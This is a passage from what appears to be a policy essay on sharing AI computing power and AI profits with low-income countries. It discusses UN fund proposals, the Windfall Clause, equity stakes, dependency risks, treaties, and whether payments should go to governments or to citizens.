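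The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks this task as completed because the task was to submit a report. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund (UN News (2026)). In July he promised to present recommendations soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still describes the fund as a proposal, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

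Even $3 billion would buy little computing power per country if it were split equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable. Each would get about $33 million, enough to rent about 930 chips for a year at $4 an hour per chip. By comparison, India's subsidized pool has more than 38,000 chips.

Other plans are regional. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) covers an initiative by the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme. *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a proposal from a November summit in Barbados. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (Chatham House, 2026) recommends "compute coalitions", in which countries pool their chips and expertise, and gives Brazil's program as an example.

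| Plan | What it offers | Money | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | Basic AI capacity in the least prepared countries | Target of $3 billion, all voluntary | Proposed | allAfrica |
| African AI fund | AI projects across the continent | $60 billion | Announced in early 2025 | United Nations |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | AI development in Africa | At least $1 billion | Starting in five countries | Whitehead |
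| Regional pools of chips | A basic level of computing power | From governments, businesses and foundations | Proposed in November | Xinhua |
| Brazil's AI plan | 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners | Brazilian program | Under way | Chatham House |

The largest sum in the table is one of the least certain. The UN report warned that several recent announcements, which it didn't name, had no identified source of funding. Development banks also tend to count loans and private investment in such totals, so some of this money will have to be repaid.

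UNDP has also signed a partnership with GSMA, the mobile operators' association, that prioritizes computing power for African developers (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). Chatham House describes an African project that charges for computing in local currencies, so a Kenyan startup that earns shillings would not have to find dollars.

Twenty-nine countries signed up when China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). China was also among more than 20 countries that offered training centers to a UN-supported network. Training is useful, but it doesn't entitle countries to chips. China's most valuable contribution so far may be its companies' open-weight models, which other countries can download and keep.

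### Chips without electricity or engineers

Shared computing power is wasted if nobody can use it. According to the UN report, the least prepared countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, and few people there have AI expertise. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* summarizes a discussion in which Martin Tisné warned of "white elephant" data centers that stand mostly idle.

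Another speaker put Africa's need at 2.5 million GPU-hours a year. About 285 chips running day and night could supply that, which would cost $10 million a year at $4 per GPU-hour. If the estimate is right, the price of chips is not what holds African developers back today. The continent would need vastly more if AI did much of the work in its clinics, schools and tax offices, so the estimate can't cover that use.

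The UN suggests starting small, with cloud services and a little local hardware. Regional pools would let several countries share one site with good electricity and use the chips more fully than if each country had its own data center. This seems right, but a country that starts small gains little independence.

Money for skills and data may do more good than money for chips. A UN scientific panel found that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. It recommends that countries test models with native speakers. Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) notes that heavily indebted governments have little to spend on AI industries, and argues that helping local businesses adopt the technology is a better opportunity.

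### Why donors would pay, and what they would fear

The UN report presents its fund as an investment rather than charity, because countries that learn to use AI become new markets. It also suggests that companies provide computing credits or training at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to those markets and to local talent. This gives companies a reason to take part, but it also makes the help resemble an introductory discount, which is profitable if users come to depend on the product.

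*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) argues that the United States should keep the most powerful computing clusters for itself and its closest allies, and supply partners elsewhere with "subfrontier" computing power. This is meant to crowd out Chinese technology and draw undecided countries closer to Washington. The paper also recommends helping partners get useful AI applications, partly so that they want less frontier computing power of their own. A poor country could gain a lot under this plan, but the United States would be sharing AI to keep its lead.

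Donors also worry about where the chips end up. Smugglers have already brought advanced chips to China, and a recipient could rent its computing power to a foreign army or to criminals. The donor can reduce this risk by keeping the chips at home, letting recipients use them over the internet, and checking who the users are. But then the donor can also watch what recipients do and cut off their access.

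This conflict is much milder for AI that does little harm if misused. A math tutor or an app that recognizes diseased cassava leaves can run on an open-weight model and cheap hardware, so donors could give it away permanently. Donors have an added reason to be cautious with more powerful models because, according to the panel's brief, users can get around safety protections more easily in some less common languages.

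### The Windfall Clause

Grants depend on the donor's budget each year. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies instead commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. A company might sign because the promise improves its reputation and costs almost nothing today, since it would owe money only if it became enormously profitable.

The clause works like an income tax whose brackets are set as shares of world output. Suppose a company gives away none of its profit below 0.1% of world output, 1% of the profit between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of the profit between 1% and 10%. If world output is $120 trillion, the first bracket ends at $120 billion and the second at $1.2 trillion.

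A company with a yearly profit of $2.4 trillion would then give away $10.8 billion (1% of $1.08 trillion) plus $240 billion (20% of $1.2 trillion). That totals $250.8 billion, or a little over 10% of its profit. The last column shows the amount per person if the money were divided equally among the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries.

| Company's yearly profit | Amount it gives away | Per person |
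|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $300 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.26 |
| $2.4 trillion | $250.8 billion | $37 |

At its top level, the clause would raise more than rich countries now give in aid, but a company making $300 billion would owe less than the UN's target for its fund. The amount given away also depends on how many companies share the profit. Eight companies earning $300 billion each would make the same $2.4 trillion in total but give away only $14.4 billion. Basing the brackets on the whole industry's profit would fix this, but rival companies would then have to agree on who pays what.

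The money would also come late. A country could lose most of its outsourcing jobs while every AI company was still making losses or earning profits below the first threshold.

The other weakness is enforcement. A company could move profit into a subsidiary that never signed the agreement, or persuade the other parties to release it from its commitment. From 2019, OpenAI had a related arrangement that capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, whose mission was to benefit humanity. In 2025, OpenAI abolished the cap, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change, but foreign governments had no say in it, even though the nonprofit's mission covered their citizens too.

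### Owning part of the companies

Davidson's advice that middle powers buy stakes in AI companies could also apply to poorer countries. The shares would act like insurance, because they should gain value if AI takes over jobs and erodes the tax base. If AI does less than expected, the shares lose value, but more people keep their jobs.

In the Windfall Clause example, low- and middle-income countries would need to own a little over a tenth of the company to receive as much from dividends as from the clause, assuming it paid out its whole profit. A tenth of Anthropic would have cost about $97 billion at its $965 billion valuation, or $14 for each person in those countries. Kenya, with roughly 55 million people, would owe about $770 million. Its taxes on foreign digital companies raised $12 million in a year, so it would have to borrow the money or take it from schools and clinics. It would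 also be betting on one company at a price that already reflects high expectations.

A donor could give shares instead of cash. If the UN's $3 billion went into Anthropic stock at that valuation, it would buy 0.3% of the company. If Anthropic ever earned $2.4 trillion a year and paid it all out, the fund would receive about $7.5 billion annually, provided the company hadn't diluted the fund's stake by issuing new shares. A real fund would invest in many companies, including chipmakers, and could expect less extreme results. Money invested for the future also can't be spent on current needs, such as teachers' salaries.

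Shares are harder to take back than aid. A donor can end a grant by leaving it out of next year's budget, while a government that seizes a foreigner's shares has to override property law and may frighten other investors. Governments can still cut foreign owners off from their assets, as Western governments did in 2022 when they froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine.

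A country can also lose its shares if its own government sells them. In 1875, a year before Egypt's creditors took control of its finances, its ruler, Ismail, sold Egypt's 44% of the Suez Canal Company to Britain for about £4 million. The shares went on to earn money for Britain. A fund for future generations would need rules that stop a desperate or corrupt government from selling its shares.

A 0.3% stake gives its owner income but hardly any influence, especially in companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Many countries could pool their stakes and vote together, but if they became a powerful bloc, the US government might restrict foreign ownership on national security grounds, as it already does in other sensitive industries. Even a majority of shareholders couldn't have kept Fable 5 online in June 2026, because the order bound the company regardless of who owned it.

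### Does sharing restore leverage?

A country that receives free computing time gains nothing new to withhold from the donor, who can cut off the supply. In January 2025, the US government froze most of its foreign aid, and clinics that relied on American money for HIV treatment closed or reduced their services, some within days. That funding had saved millions of lives over two decades, and African governments had been right to accept it, but depending on it left many of them with no quick way to replace it.

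Free AI could have the same double effect. Suppose Kenya uses a donated model to advise farmers and stops training agricultural officers. Farmers may get better advice. But after ten years, hardly anyone would be left to do the work if the donor withdrew the model, so a threat to withdraw it would be much more powerful.

Sharing can help if it gives a country an alternative to its foreign AI supplier. If a shared regional data center could run an open-weight model for Kenyan hospitals, they could bargain harder over the price of a foreign AI service, as the German manufacturer could, and the health ministry would have less to fear from regulating that service. This works only if the center can operate without the foreign supplier, so credits on that supplier's own cloud would not strengthen the hospitals' bargaining position.

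Kenya would also depend on the country that hosts the center. Neighboring governments sometimes quarrel, and a host short of electricity may serve its own citizens first. A joint board and sites in two or three countries would reduce these risks.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to shut off a foreign model in an emergency, and she wants this to be a condition of sale. The switch would protect Barbados from an AI agent that was attacking its banks, but not from losing a model it needed. Using the switch would also do more harm once hospitals relied on the model.

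A treaty could give countries a legal right to computing power and AI revenue that they would otherwise receive as gifts. Most current proposals don't go that far. For example, Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests shared access to computing power, but supported by a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme. Countries could still withdraw from a treaty, but it could slow them down. The United States had to give a year's notice before it left the World Health Organization in January 2026. Fable 5's foreign customers got no warning, and a year's notice would have helped them a lot.

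The United States currently has little interest in such a treaty. In September 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Chatham House concludes that the UN's current process can't bind either AI power.

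That could change if the AI powers wanted something from everyone else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests sharing AI resources to persuade countries without frontier developers to join a safety treaty. It cites a 2025 report on international benefit sharing by Dennis and colleagues, which argued that leading countries might also agree to share in order to expand their markets. A country with no AI developers normally gives up little by signing a treaty, so its signature isn't worth much. But if developers could escape the treaty's limits by moving their data centers to countries outside it, even a small country would have leverage if it could plausibly host a large data center, because its refusal to sign could undermine the treaty.

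*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. Its members could decide together on prices and rules, so no single donor could quietly drop one of them. Members would still need chips, and if the body bought its models from American developers, a US government order could stop it from supplying anyone.

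### Paying governments or paying citizens

Shared AI income could go to a country's government or straight to its people. A government can use the money to build power lines and train nurses, which a household can't do with an extra $37 a year. In a democracy such as Portugal, voters have some control over how the government spends it. In an autocracy, a payment to the government may make the ruler less dependent on his people, as oil revenue has done.

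Who receives the money can matter a lot. In the earlier example of the copper-exporting autocracy, an AI power pays the ruler an extra 35. If it paid the same 35 to residents instead, and they spent all of it on goods with a 20% VAT, the government would collect nearly 6 in tax.

| | Ruler receives the 35 | Residents receive the 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on residents | 45 | 51 |
| Copper, aid and other foreign money | 75 | 40 |
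| Total | 120 | 91 |
| Residents' share of revenue | 38% | 56% |

Residents are better off, and the government has to collect more than half of its money from them. If tax collection leads people to demand more from the government, as it did in Kananga, they may also gain some political influence. The evidence on remittances is a reason not to expect too much, because a ruler can cut public services once families can pay for private ones.

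The ruler would also have less revenue than the 100 he had before foreign AI arrived, so he has a strong reason to refuse. He can block the payments by denying a license to the mobile money service that would deliver them, or he can demand a share for his supporters. The AI power wants his copper and a military base, and it has little reason to insist on paying people who can't supply either.

Some campaigners want everyone to receive an income from AI as a right. The AI Pledge for Humanity, which has more than 1,000 signers, calls for a permanent, unconditional income from AI's gains. Even $1 a day for everyone in low- and middle-income countries would cost about $2.5 trillion a year, slightly more than the entire profit of the giant company in the Windfall Clause example.

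People defend such payments where they exist. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor halved it because of a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. His successor won the next election after promising to restore the full amount. Alaskans could vote against the cut because their own state government had made it. Kenyans whose dividend came from a fund in New York or Geneva would have no such vote unless the fund's rules gave them one.
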